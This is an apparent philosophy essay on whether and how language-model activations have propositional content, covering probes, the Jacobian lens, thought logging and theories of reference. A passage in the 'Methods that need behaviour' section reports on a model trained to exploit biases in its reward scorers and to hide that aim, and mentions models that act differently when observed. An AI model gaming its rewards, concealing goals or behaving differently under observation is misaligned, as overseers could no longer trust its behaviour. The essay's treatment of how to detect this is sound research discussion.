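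A direction may still separate true from false statements without representing truth. In the training examples, the true statements are usually also the ones that experts believe, so a direction that tracked expert opinion would separate them equally well. A better test would use facts that the model learns only from its prompt, such as where Maria's flatmate keeps the cups, because experts have no opinion about them. But a direction that passed this test might only track agreement with the prompt.

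In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann reject general arguments that language models can't have beliefs. They point out that tracking the truth often helps a system achieve other goals, and they consider it largely an empirical question whether a given model has beliefs.

By itself, a truth direction would at most mark a statement as true. To identify the content of the state, we would still need to know the statement or recover it with a method such as propositional probes.

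### Reading words and sentences off activations

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues look for a global workspace with a more open-ended method, which they call the Jacobian lens. It produces a ranked list of the words or word fragments that an activation tends to make the model produce, on average over a thousand prompts, even if the model won't produce them in the text at hand.

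For instance, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the readout, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then exchanged the spider and ant components of the activations and left the rest unchanged. If an activation h had a spider component of 0.9 and an ant component of 0.1, the new activation would be

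h′ = h − 0.8 × spider + 0.8 × ant

where "spider" and "ant" stand for the vectors that the lens assigns to those words. After the exchange, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

The same kind of exchange, tried on 50 prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 70% of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers did, by a median of about 17%. The model therefore seems to use the concept before it has worked out the answer, which suggests that the "ant" vector doesn't simply contain some of the number 6.

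The same swap, replacing "France" with "China", changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, however, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling their strength raised this to 101. In most of the failures, the original concept had been weak in the readout before the swap.

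Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens gives a "bag of concepts". A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the concepts are bound together. One of their experiments comes close to Chalmers's example. They told a model either to think or not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied an unrelated sentence. The concept reached the top five words in nearly every trial under both instructions. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of the trials in which the model was told not to think about the concept, and in none of the others. A reader could use such words to guess which instruction the model had received, but the readout doesn't contain the "not".

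Other methods produce whole sentences. Gurnee and colleagues mention three:

- Researchers can insert an activation into a new prompt and let the model itself put it into words.
- They can train a second model to answer questions about activations.
- They can train a pair of networks, one of which turns an activation into text while the other rebuilds the activation from that text.

A sentence can express "not" and specify who did what to whom, which a list of words can't. But these methods require much more computation than the lens, and the sentences may be confabulations with no basis in the activation. Confabulation is especially worrying because a language model can produce a plausible sentence from very little information. If a text mentions Greg and a hospital, "Greg is a nurse" is a reasonable guess whether or not the activation contains that information.

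The third method includes a check because the text must contain enough information to rebuild the activation. However, the two networks could develop a private code in which an English sentence carries the right information without having its ordinary meaning. To test for this, researchers could replace the sentence with a paraphrase and see whether the second network still rebuilds the activation.

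### From measurements to that-clauses

We can describe the result of each method either with only extensional statements about vectors, words and effects, or with a that-clause. The example of a sentence-producing method is invented.

| Method | Extensional statement | Report with a that-clause |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional probe | In the binding subspace, the activation at "Greg" is similar to the one at "nurse" and not to the one at "physicist". | The model represents that Greg is a nurse. |
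| Truth direction | The activation for "China is bigger than the Vatican" lies on the same side of a boundary as those for most sentences labelled "true". | The model represents it as true that China is bigger than the Vatican. |
| Jacobian lens | Exchanging two components of the activations changed the top answer from 8 to 6. | The model had represented that the animal that spins webs is a spider. |
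| Sentence-producing method | Given this activation, a network outputs "The red cup is on the left". | The model represents that the red cup is on the left. |

The reports don't follow from the extensional statements, so each report needs further evidence. A that-clause distinguishes one proposition from others, and the activations should make the same distinction. Propositional probes do fairly well at detecting it, because their output changes if Greg and Laura exchange jobs and stays the same if the text is in Spanish.

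The spider experiment supports a weaker claim than the that-clause in the table. It shows that the model used something corresponding to "spider" to reach its answer. We supply "the animal that spins webs" from the prompt, and the experiment doesn't show that the model joined this description to "spider".

The model should also use the pattern. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers located activations that were important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". After they changed the model to complete the sentence with "Rome", it also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. This is some reason to say that the model now represented the tower as being in Rome. But the model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", and it seemed to handle "cheese" and "fromage" separately. The change may have affected certain strings of words more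 than a proposition.

Millière and Buckner suggest using errors as a further test, if a theory of content already specifies what would count as an error. Suppose the flatmate has put the red cup on the left, but the robot goes right. A probe applied to the robot's activations outputs "right", and changing the activations so that the probe outputs "left" sends the robot left. The mistake then probably came from misrepresenting where the cup was. If the probe had already output "left", we would look for a fault in the arm or in how the robot used its record.

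Even a pattern that passes these tests may not justify an unqualified that-clause. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "The model represents that the passage is in French" fits the first result and "The model represents that the passage is in Spanish" fits the second, so we have to say which process each report is about.

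People chose the words in all of these reports. Replacing the label "nurse" with "N17" throughout the probe's training data would produce exactly the same probe, because training uses the label only to sort the examples. How the examples are sorted does affect the result. In research on Othello-playing models, sorting squares by "black" and "white" gave very different results from sorting them by "mine" and "yours". Researchers can try several ways of sorting and find out which fits the activations best, so the labels can be wrong about a model. This doesn't settle whether an account of content that relied on human labels would be circular.

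A that-clause is justified only relative to the alternatives that someone has tested. For example, if every message in a probe's training data described the red cup as Maria's, "Maria's cup is on the left" would fit the probe's output as well as "the red cup is on the left".

### Thought logging

Chalmers hopes that such methods will lead to thought logging, a running list of a system's attitudes drawn from a full description of its computations. In his chess example, the log contains the goal of winning, a judgement with a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. Unlike a list of concepts, the log specifies propositions and the system's attitudes towards them.

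The list might never end, because, as Chalmers notes, a system that believes p arguably also has the dispositional belief that p or q, for every q. A robot with a record that the red cup is on the left would then also believe that the red cup is on the left or seven is even. Chalmers suggests logging only occurrent attitudes, or only the most significant ones, or letting people search for the attitudes that interest them.

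A critic could reply that the length of the list is only a symptom of the problem. Two models might both answer "yes" when asked whether p or q is true, one because it has stored this answer and the other because it has stored only p and works the answer out when asked. A log of dispositional beliefs would describe both models in the same way, although they could behave differently later. If both learned that p was false, the second would stop answering "yes" unless it had reason to think q was true, but the first might keep giving its stored answer.

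Chalmers partly answers this by proposing to add "mechanism logging", which would record how a system comes to have each attitude. A log could then list p as stored and "p or q" as derivable. But the log would need a limit on how much work a derivation may take. Otherwise a system that stored the rules of chess would count as believing every consequence of those rules, including which moves win in positions it could never analyse.

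Logging only what is active avoids this problem but can leave out information that guides behaviour. When Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to continue a text with lines of a certain length, it broke the lines at about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens readout. When they asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared at 20 positions and the model answered 46. The model presumably used some measure of line length in both cases, but a log based on the lens would have omitted it in the first.

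The lens can record some calculations as they happen. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout at successively later layers. Even here, the readout contains only the numbers, and we supply the proposition that 4 + 17 = 21.

### Methods that need behaviour

Friedman and Duede think methods that look inside a model are too fragile to establish by themselves that it has beliefs, desires or intentions. Researchers typically list the features of a belief and then look for an internal state that has them. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, such states should generally be true, cohere with one another, occur across different subjects and guide what the system does.

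The main objection is that other states can have these features too. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for the purpose of acting. Suppose the robot treats the stove as hot whenever a child is in the kitchen, however weak the evidence, and stops doing so when the child leaves. It accepts that the stove is hot but may not believe it, because a belief should respond to evidence and not to what is at stake. Probes that only separate sentences labelled "true" from sentences labelled "false" cannot detect this difference.

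Friedman and Duede therefore want to start by observing how a model behaves in varied circumstances. Researchers would vary its training, its prompts, the tools it can use and how much of a conversation it retains. Friedman and Duede compare this approach to research on electric fish, which change their electric fields to avoid interfering with each other. Scientists first studied this response with signals that covered the whole fish. After watching the fish catch prey, they realised that such signals mostly served for communication and that prey produced much narrower ones. When they used narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

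This is a good argument against inferring belief from a probe alone, but a weaker one against claims about content. The robot's state has the same propositional content whether the robot believes or merely accepts that the stove is hot, so a probe that doesn't distinguish the two attitudes could still identify that content correctly. The worry about truth and expert opinion is more serious for claims about content, because it concerns what the state represents.

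Behaviour can also mislead, and Friedman and Duede mention models that act differently when they detect an observer. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this aim. A correct answer to "What is 17 times 23?" would not reveal the aim, but the words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens readout even for harmless questions like this one. They never appeared in the readout of a comparison model without the hidden aim.

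The evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the researchers knew about the aim and so knew which words to count. Someone who didn't know might have seen no significance in "reward" and "bias" in a list that consisted mostly of words like "chat" and "assistant". The two words together also don't express the proposition that the model will get a higher score by exploiting a bias.

Friedman and Duede would keep internal methods but stop treating them as the main part of the work. Researchers could combine the two approaches in the stove example. They could vary the evidence that the stove is hot and, separately, whether a child is in the kitchen, and check a probe's output each time. If the output changed with the evidence but not with the child's presence, the probed state would look more like a belief than an acceptance. Researchers could then edit that state to see whether the robot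 started putting its hand on the stove.

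## What fixes the subject matter of a state

Even if the robot's state followed the evidence about the stove and controlled its hand, researchers would still need a reason to say the state is about the stove rather than the light the stove reflects into the camera. The problem is harder to ignore in a model that processes only text. Suppose such a model has a pattern of activation, G, that occurs when a text concerns grapefruit, including German texts and English ones that describe the fruit without naming it. G could represent grapefruits, or it could represent the word "grapefruit" together with its translations and paraphrases. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, uses grapefruits to raise this question.

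The answer affects propositional content. If G is about the fruit, a state that combines it with a representation of sourness could represent that grapefruits are sour. If G is about the word, the combined state could at most represent something like the claim that "sour" often occurs near "grapefruit", which might be true even if every writer were wrong about how grapefruits taste.

### Information

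Dretske gave an exact definition of information in 1981. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r and k) = 1, and P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is what the receiver already knows about s. Suppose a grapefruit is equally likely to be in the fridge, the bowl or the shopping bag, and a message that is never wrong rules out the fridge. For someone who knows nothing else, the probability that the grapefruit is in the bowl rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so the message doesn't carry the information that it is there. For someone who has already looked in the bag, the probability rises from 1/2 to 1, so the same message does carry it.

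Dretske's definition mentions knowledge, which he explained as belief caused by information, so the definition seems circular. He answered that one can apply it again to the receiver's earlier knowledge, and so on, until one reaches signals whose information doesn't depend on any earlier knowledge. That works if such signals exist. With a language model it is unclear how to start, because k, the receiver's earlier knowledge, would presumably be whatever the weights represent about grapefruits, and nobody can say what that is without a theory of content.

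If we leave k aside, then under the strict definition G is more plausibly about the word than about the fruit. When G occurs, the text almost certainly contains some expression for grapefruit, but no fact about actual grapefruits is certain, since the text may be fictional or mistaken.

Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, describes a looser notion, on which one thing carries information about another if it changes the other's probability. G then carries information about grapefruits, because people write about them partly as a result of growing and eating them. But it also carries information about breakfast and certain medicines. If we said that G represents whatever it correlates with most strongly, it would represent the word. Shea points out that this is a bad rule in general, because an animal's internal state may represent predators even if it correlates more closely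 with a pattern of shadow on the animal's retina. So G's close correlation with words is not enough to make it a state about words.

A theory based on causes instead of probabilities has the same trouble with mistakes as Armstrong had with the white cup under a red lamp. If a writer describes a pomelo she has mistaken for a grapefruit, the pomelo indirectly causes G, so G would seem to mean "grapefruit or pomelo". In *Naturalizing Content* (1991), Boghossian explains how Fodor tried to solve this "disjunction problem". Roughly, G means grapefruit if pomelos cause G only because grapefruits do, and not the other way round. This gives the right result for the pomelo, since nobody would mistake a pomelo for a grapefruit if nobody wrote about grapefruits.

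For the word, however, the dependence seems to run in the wrong direction. Grapefruits can affect a text-only model only through text, so if expressions for grapefruit stopped causing G, grapefruits would stop causing it too. But if grapefruits died out, old cookbooks would still cause G. Boghossian considers a similar objection about cows and the patterns of light they send to the eye. Fodor replied that with enough background theory, almost any glimpse or whiff can make someone think of a cow, and that a simple concept can't be about such an open-ended collection. He could say the same about G, because in the right conversation "the thing I can't have with my pills" might cause it as reliably as "grapefruit" does.

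Shea raises a different worry, that nobody has explained where the dependence comes from. If pomelos' effect on G depends on grapefruits' effect *because* G means grapefruit, the explanation is circular.

### Ideal conditions

Another way to deal with mistakes is to ignore the situations in which they happen. On this approach, G represents whatever would cause it in conditions where only one kind of thing could. Boghossian calls these "type 1 situations". As with Armstrong's repeatable circumstances, someone has to specify them without mentioning content.

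One proposal is to choose the conditions in which a creature's cognitive mechanisms work as they evolved to. Boghossian accepts several of Fodor's objections to this. One is that evolution may sometimes favour a mechanism that hides the truth. Another is that one thought can lead to another without any malfunction, as when someone musing about horses starts to think about cows. Similarly, a language model that is working properly might produce G while processing a text about marmalade that never mentions grapefruit.

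Boghossian argues more generally that such conditions can't be listed without mentioning other beliefs. Suppose a person with good eyesight looks at a grapefruit in a bowl in daylight. She will probably think it is a grapefruit, but not if she believes the bowl contains wax fruit or the shop had only pomelos left. Requiring that she have no such beliefs would use the notion we wanted to explain, and the list of beliefs to rule out would never end, because almost any belief can make a difference in combination with others.

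In a language model, the prompt can interfere in a similar way, for example by stating that "grapefruit" is a smuggler's code word or that a spelling exercise follows. The conditions would have to exclude every prompt that leads the model to take the word in an unusual way, but the word "take" already presupposes content.

A defender could in principle list the suitable inputs as mere strings of letters, without mentioning belief or meaning, but the list would not explain why those strings fix what G is about. Such a list is possible because a model's possible inputs are finite. If there are 100,000 word fragments and an input has 1,000 of them, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs. If the strings are on the list because the model is right about grapefruits in them, the account is circular. If they are on it for no reason, a different list on which G is about the word "grapefruit" would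 be equally good.

Some philosophers think that arguments of this kind don't rule out every theory of ideal conditions, and that each theory has to be judged separately. This seems fair for simple devices. The robot with the two-setting record had no other beliefs that could interfere, so "the camera works and the light is on" might be enough to specify its ideal conditions. Such a theory is much less promising for a language model, because almost any earlier sentence can change the effect of a later one.

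### What training selected for

Function theories of content appeal to a state's history instead of ideal conditions. On a standard version, a state represents a condition if it has the function of carrying information about that condition, and it has this function because selection favoured it for carrying that information. The 2026 conference paper gives the example of a frog. If certain brain activity helped ancestral frogs reproduce by carrying information about flies, the same activity in a living frog represents flies. When the frog snaps at a pellet, the activity still represents a fly, so it misrepresents the pellet.

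Training can take the place of evolution. In next-word prediction, a model might get the words "She cut a pink" from a text that continues with "grapefruit". The model gives a probability to every possible next word, and the training procedure calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next word. The penalty is about 4.6 if the model gave "grapefruit" a probability of 0.01, and about 0.7 if it gave 0.5. The procedure then changes the weights slightly to reduce the penalty. After a huge number of such steps, the weights that produce G are there because G improved predictions.

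It is less clear what G carried information about when it improved predictions. The procedure only compares predicted text with actual text, which suggests that the information was about words. But "grapefruit" occurs near "sour" largely because grapefruits are sour, so one could say that G helped by tracking the fruit.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) contains a thought experiment that counts against the second answer. In it, a community speaks English*, which has the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If its speakers happened to produce the same texts as we do, a model trained on those texts would plausibly end up with the same weights. So if "grapefruit" meant hammers in English*, G would have helped with prediction just as much.

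A defender of function theories can reply that the two models have different histories, and that history fixes the subject matter. The frog's brain would also be the same if its ancestors had lived on nutritious pellets. But its ancestors did live on flies, whereas grapefruit affected whether the model's predictions succeeded only through what people had written. For a model trained only in this way, the word "grapefruit" seems to be a better answer than the fruit.

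Many models then go through reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, describes the version in which people's assessments of a model's answers guide further changes to its weights. Grapefruit raises the blood levels of some cholesterol drugs, so if a user asks whether he can eat it while taking one of them, a well-informed assessor prefers the answer "no". A state that helps the model give this answer may now persist partly because of the effects of actual grapefruit. On a function theory, G could then change from being about the word to being about the fruit, even if its pattern of activation stayed the same.

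However, the training rewards answers that the assessor approves of. If all the assessors believed that grapefruit was harmless, training would favour states that led the model to say so. One could conclude that G's function is to carry information about what people believe about grapefruit, in which case the explanation of its content mentions belief. Automatic rewards avoid this. For example, a robot could get a reward whenever a scanner in the fruit bowl detected a grapefruit. People would have built the scanner, but only the fruit and the machine would determine whether an attempt succeeded. So a function theory can be reductive and still imply that a state is about grapefruit, though it does so most convincingly for systems whose training depends on how the world responds to what they do.

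### What designers and users intend

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* rejects training history as the source of a model's functions, because AI systems are artefacts that people make and use for purposes. It instead defines an AI system as having a "deployment function" to do X if agents design, deploy or use it to do X. A component of the system has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to what the system is for by doing F.

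By these definitions, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer questions about food has the function of answering them, even if its only training was to predict words. If G contributes to that function by carrying information about grapefruits, it represents grapefruits. In a program that people use to solve crosswords, the same pattern might contribute by carrying information about a ten-letter word.

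Engineers don't know what G is, so one could object that they can't intend it to do anything. The paper responds with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know this, but they intended the concrete to survive in the sea, and the paper argues that this intention is enough to give the minerals the function of forming plates.

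This account allows for error, because a G that occurs when no grapefruit is involved fails to make its contribution. The paper also argues that the account suits researchers who look inside models, since they usually want to know why a system does well or badly at its current task rather than what happened during its training.

The comparison with concrete is incomplete. We can give one fairly clear description of how the minerals help, but G helps the chatbot answer questions about food both by carrying information about expressions for grapefruit and by carrying information about grapefruits. Knowing what the chatbot is for doesn't settle which of these is G's own contribution. One could reply that users want true answers, and that only information about the fruit explains why the answers are true. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes the answers are already about fruit.

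The account also reintroduces belief vocabulary, because intending that a chatbot answer questions about grapefruits is a propositional attitude whose content already concerns grapefruits. The account would therefore be circular as an explanation of content in general. If the aim is only to explain how AI systems get their content, the circularity is not vicious, because one could explain people's intentions in some other way, perhaps by evolution and learning.

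The account could also become circular when one AI system deploys another. Coding agents can start other agents and give them tasks. If a model deploys a second model to check prices in a supermarket, whether the first model has intentions about grapefruits is part of the question. We could trace the second model's function back to the person who started the first, but she may never have thought about supermarkets.

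### Borrowed reference

People who have never seen a grapefruit can talk about grapefruits, because they learned the word from others whose use of it goes back to the fruit. Several philosophers think language models can borrow reference in a similar way.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) tell the story of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because an AI system called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. She asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's structure, but that doesn't help, because with other training data the same program could have evaluated people's politics. The bank can also tell her that programmers trained SmartCredit by comparing its outputs with scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases.

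Cappelen and Dever explain content by such outside connections, and they remove whatever they think applies only to humans. According to Saul Kripke, someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she learned it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to her pet aardvark, she no longer refers to the emperor. Cappelen and Dever drop the intention. Under their principle for names, as quoted by Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a system can denote whatever is the "dominant causal source" of the information it received in training. This condition mentions neither belief nor intention. Grapefruits are presumably the main source of what the training texts contain about grapefruit, so if we extend the principle from names to kinds of thing, G denotes the fruit.

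Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions and other attitudes. They hold that language models lack these and conclude that the models' outputs are meaningless. In their main example, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what the object is, so her hearers would naturally interpret her as saying something true. Most people would still judge that she has said something false, so her own state of mind seems to settle which kind of bat she means.

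They think it would be enough for Sita to have two separate concepts of a bat, one of which leads her to speak, even if she has no conscious intention. They deny that language models have even this, partly because a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whatever it means. But only the starting vector is the same. The model's layers then revise it to fit the surrounding text, so by the time the model produces its next word, it may well have different states for the two kinds of bat.

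Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a stronger objection to the causal principle. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If Muhammad Ali were the main source of a model's information about the name, the principle would imply that the model refers to him even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the model's state differs between that conversation and one about Ali, so each state may have its own source. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that everything has causes and few effects represent their causes. A pattern doesn't represent grapefruits just because grapefruits are among its causes, so the principle needs an account of how the system uses the pattern.

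Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain how people can learn so much from outputs even if the outputs are meaningless. On their account, readers supply an "ersatz" meaning by treating the text as if a competent speaker had produced it. Someone might do the same with an ant's trail in the sand that happened to form an English sentence.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald argue that a language model's outputs can have meaning even if the model has no beliefs or intentions. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if the page blew into the machine. New sentences can inherit meaning too. If a program replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with "Plato", the result is false but still meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of its input. They suggest that language models similarly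 preserve the intelligibility of the text they learn from.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with English* again. The model would produce the same outputs if the words meant something else, so they think it responds to statistical patterns and not to intelligibility. But the texts would still be perfectly intelligible to speakers of English*. The thought experiment changes only what the texts mean, so it doesn't seem to refute Lederman and Mahowald.

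A model's printed word "grapefruit" may well refer to grapefruits, but this settles little about the content of G. The same word on a photocopied page refers to a fruit, although nothing inside the photocopier represents one. Grindrod argues that a model could use words meaningfully without meeting the conditions for mental content, because the words' meaning depends on a language that already exists.

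Borrowing also requires that the word already refer to something. It refers to grapefruits in the training texts because of how people use it, and if their use depends on their beliefs and intentions, what the model's word refers to indirectly depends on them too. As with designers, this is harmless in an account of AI content, but it would make an account of all content circular.

Lederman and Mahowald point out that models can invent new names for new things. If a chatbot suggests that Maria call her grapefruit "Percy" and then asks how Percy is, it cannot be borrowing the name's reference from earlier writers, because none of them used "Percy" for that grapefruit. Lederman and Mahowald think such cases are easy to explain if models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They also think this explanation is open to interpretivists, who hold that a system has such states if they best explain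 its behaviour.

### Interpreters

More than one interpretation may fit a system's behaviour equally well. This worry goes back to Quine and Davidson, and *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, another conference paper from 2026, applies it to Chalmers's proposal for logging a system's thoughts. Incompatible sets of attitudes could satisfy every constraint on interpretation, including the requirement to interpret the system as rational. Two logs of the same computation could then contain different beliefs, and nothing about the system would make one of them correct.

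G describes two interpretations of a chatbot. In one, it believes that grapefruits are sour and wants to tell the truth. In the other, it believes that well-informed people write "sour" about grapefruits and wants to write what they write. We could translate all its beliefs about the world into beliefs about writing in this way, adjust its desire to match, and predict exactly the same text.

The paper concludes that we must either give up interpretivism or find stricter constraints. One might be DeVita's constraint that an interpretation should fit a system's processing as well as its behaviour. The interpretation in terms of writing requires the chatbot to represent well-informed writers even when it answers a simple question about fruit. If researchers could switch off its representations of writers without affecting such answers, the other interpretation would fit better. The robot's behaviour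 also helps, because fetching a grapefruit from the bowl is not writing. But several interpretations may still meet these constraints, and we still need to explain why these constraints are the right ones.

The other problem concerns the interpreter. If G represents grapefruits because an interpreter would take it to, the interpreter must already be able to think about grapefruits. If the interpreter's thoughts get their content in the same way, then either they require a second interpreter, whose thoughts require a third, and so on, or two interpreters supply each other with content.

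An interpretivist can reply that no actual interpreter is necessary. An interpretation could be a mathematical function that assigns propositions to a system's states, and the correct one would be the function that scores best for simplicity and successful prediction. A computer could calculate the score without believing anything. This removes the regress if the scoring rule doesn't rely on judgements about what is reasonable to believe. The usual rules do rely on them, because they give higher scores to assignments that make the system reasonable, and whether a belief is a reasonable response to evidence depends on its content. Like the joint definition of belief and purpose, such an account might still work as a whole, but nobody has stated it in full.

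### People's labels on probes

Researchers who train a probe to detect G have to collect texts and label some of them "grapefruit". They need their own concept of a grapefruit to do this, so their method may seem to share the interpreter's problem.

Relying on human labels starts a regress only if the labels are supposed to give state G its content. Someone can use her knowledge of grapefruits to find G without determining what it represents, just as a thermometer can detect a fever without causing it. But if a philosopher said that G represents grapefruits *because* people would label it that way, the labellers' thoughts about grapefruits would be part of what gives G its content, and the regress would begin.

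Philosophers of neuroscience have had a similar debate. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object to Frances Egan's theory, on which content is not part of a scientific explanation of the brain. They argue that neuroscientists can't pick out the relevant neural signals without assigning contents to them. Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, answers that a provisional content can help a scientist find a neural structure without being essential to it. A researcher may start from the idea that certain cells represent edges, discover precisely what activates them, and then revise her description.

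Labels can help with G in the same way. Researchers could collect passages in which people eat or buy grapefruit and others that only mention the word, such as "'Grapefruit' has ten letters", and check whether G is active in both. If it is active only in the first kind, G is not just a detector for a string of letters. But everything in the experiment is text, so someone who thinks G represents a way of *using* the word can accept the result. We can learn from the experiment what activates G, but we still need a theory of content to determine whether G is about the fruit.

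### Content as a gloss

Egan doubts that there is a further fact of this kind. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, she claims that calling a state a representation doesn't presuppose a special relation between the state and what it is about. She also claims that the same kind of state could have had a different content, or none, and that people always attribute content for practical reasons, to describe features of the mind that are not themselves about anything.

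In her view, scientists explain a cognitive ability with a computational theory that attributes only mathematical content. For early vision, the theory might be that a mechanism takes in the light intensity at each point of an image and computes how quickly the intensity changes. The theory also has an "ecological component", a set of general facts about the normal environment, such as that intensity tends to change sharply at the edges of objects. These facts explain why the mechanism helps an animal to see. "This cell represents an edge" is a gloss, an informal description that connects the theory with the ability scientists wanted to explain and lets them count some runs of the process as mistakes.

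The best gloss for a state depends on what we want to explain. The same state in a frog correlates with flies, food and small dark moving things. Egan would let a biologist choose "fly" to describe the frog's place in its environment, "food" to explain how it survives, and "small dark moving thing" to explain how it catches prey.

The theory would treat G the same way. It would describe how the model computes and uses G, and the ecological component would add that texts containing "grapefruit" mostly come from people who know the fruit. We could then say that G represents grapefruits when we explain the model's advice about medicines, and that it represents a word when we explain how the model solves a crossword, without treating either description as the single true one.

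This makes the argument over grapefruits much less important, and it avoids the circularity objection, since Egan doesn't offer a reductive account of content. But the purposes that justify a gloss are people's purposes, and these have content. If their content is also a gloss, we can ask whose purposes justify that gloss. Egan may accept that the same practical considerations apply to people too, but this would not satisfy someone who hoped to learn what makes any state about anything.

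A reader commenting on Egan's summary objects that describing something as a "prey-catching mechanism" is already an interpretation, so the theory isn't free of content. Egan agrees that scientists describe what they want to explain in such terms, but she denies that the explanation must contain them. Shagrir makes a related point in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, that there may be no single answer to which computation a physical system performs. This matters less for a language model's arithmetic, which engineers wrote down, than for the larger steps researchers try to find in the model.

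Shea defends a more realist view. A system's states really do correlate with things in the environment where it operates, and the system has a history of training or evolution. If content consists of such relations, it is a real property of the system and explains how the system manages to deal with its surroundings. Shea reports in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that Egan has objected to Shea's later account on the grounds that it relies on practical considerations without acknowledging it and leaves content with nothing to explain.

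### A reply from neuroscience

According to Egan, content would belong to the scientific theory only if scientists used it to tell one kind of state from another and a natural relation fixed it independently of the scientists' purposes. She thinks scientists instead distinguish states by the mathematical function each computes. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's standards and argues that some research meets them.

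His example is a 2017 study in which Chang and Tsao recorded cells in the brains of macaques looking at faces. They described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for shape, such as the width of the face and the height of the eyes, and 25 for appearance, such as the texture of the skin. Each cell responded as if it multiplied these numbers by its own set of 50 weights and added up the results, an operation called a dot product.

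A face described by one number for shape and one for appearance might be (0.5, 0.9). A cell with weights (2, 0) would respond with 1.0, and a cell with weights (0, 2) would respond with 1.8. Both compute a dot product, but the first responds only to shape and the second only to appearance. Heemskerk argues that Chang and Tsao distinguish the two kinds of cell by content, since both compute the same mathematical function.

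One could object that the weights differ, so the functions do too. Heemskerk replies that the mathematics doesn't explain why a cell has these weights. The weights describe how the cell responds to features of real faces, and without that information they wouldn't help explain how a monkey recognises anyone.

He then uses two limits on the system to settle which content a state has. The system must be able to detect the property, and later stages must be able to recover it from the state. He illustrates the second limit with an imaginary neuron that fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue. An experimenter could tell the colours apart from its firing rate. But if the neurons that receive its signal treat everything above 50 as 50, the rest of the brain can't use the difference, so it can't be part of the content. Probes may likewise recover more from a model's activations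 than the model itself can use. In one brain study Heemskerk cites, only some of the information that experimenters could decode was related to behaviour.

Chang and Tsao reconstructed the faces quite accurately from about 200 cells, which makes it plausible that the monkey's brain can recover them too. Heemskerk admits that this needs further testing.

Egan could answer by accepting everything that Chang and Tsao found while still calling "represents shape" a gloss. In her reply to Mace and Roskies, she already counts the causal relation between a neural state and what experimenters vary as an essential part of the theory. She thinks such relations help determine content, and denies only that they are content. The remaining dispute is whether the two limits leave one content or several from which scientists choose for their own purposes.

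Heemskerk treats "face" as a gloss because Chang and Tsao never define it. "Shape" belongs to their theory only in a technical sense, as a set of measurements. By that standard, "grapefruit" and "the word 'grapefruit'" are probably both glosses for G. The content belonging to a theory of G would be a precisely defined property, perhaps one that many passages about buying, eating and growing the fruit share, and that later layers of the model can distinguish from others.

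For a text-only model, the limit on detection favours something close to the word as the subject matter, since a grapefruit can affect the model only through text. The household robot has a camera. If G occurred when a grapefruit rolled silently into view, and later layers used G to guide the arm, then G could be about the fruit by both of Heemskerk's limits.
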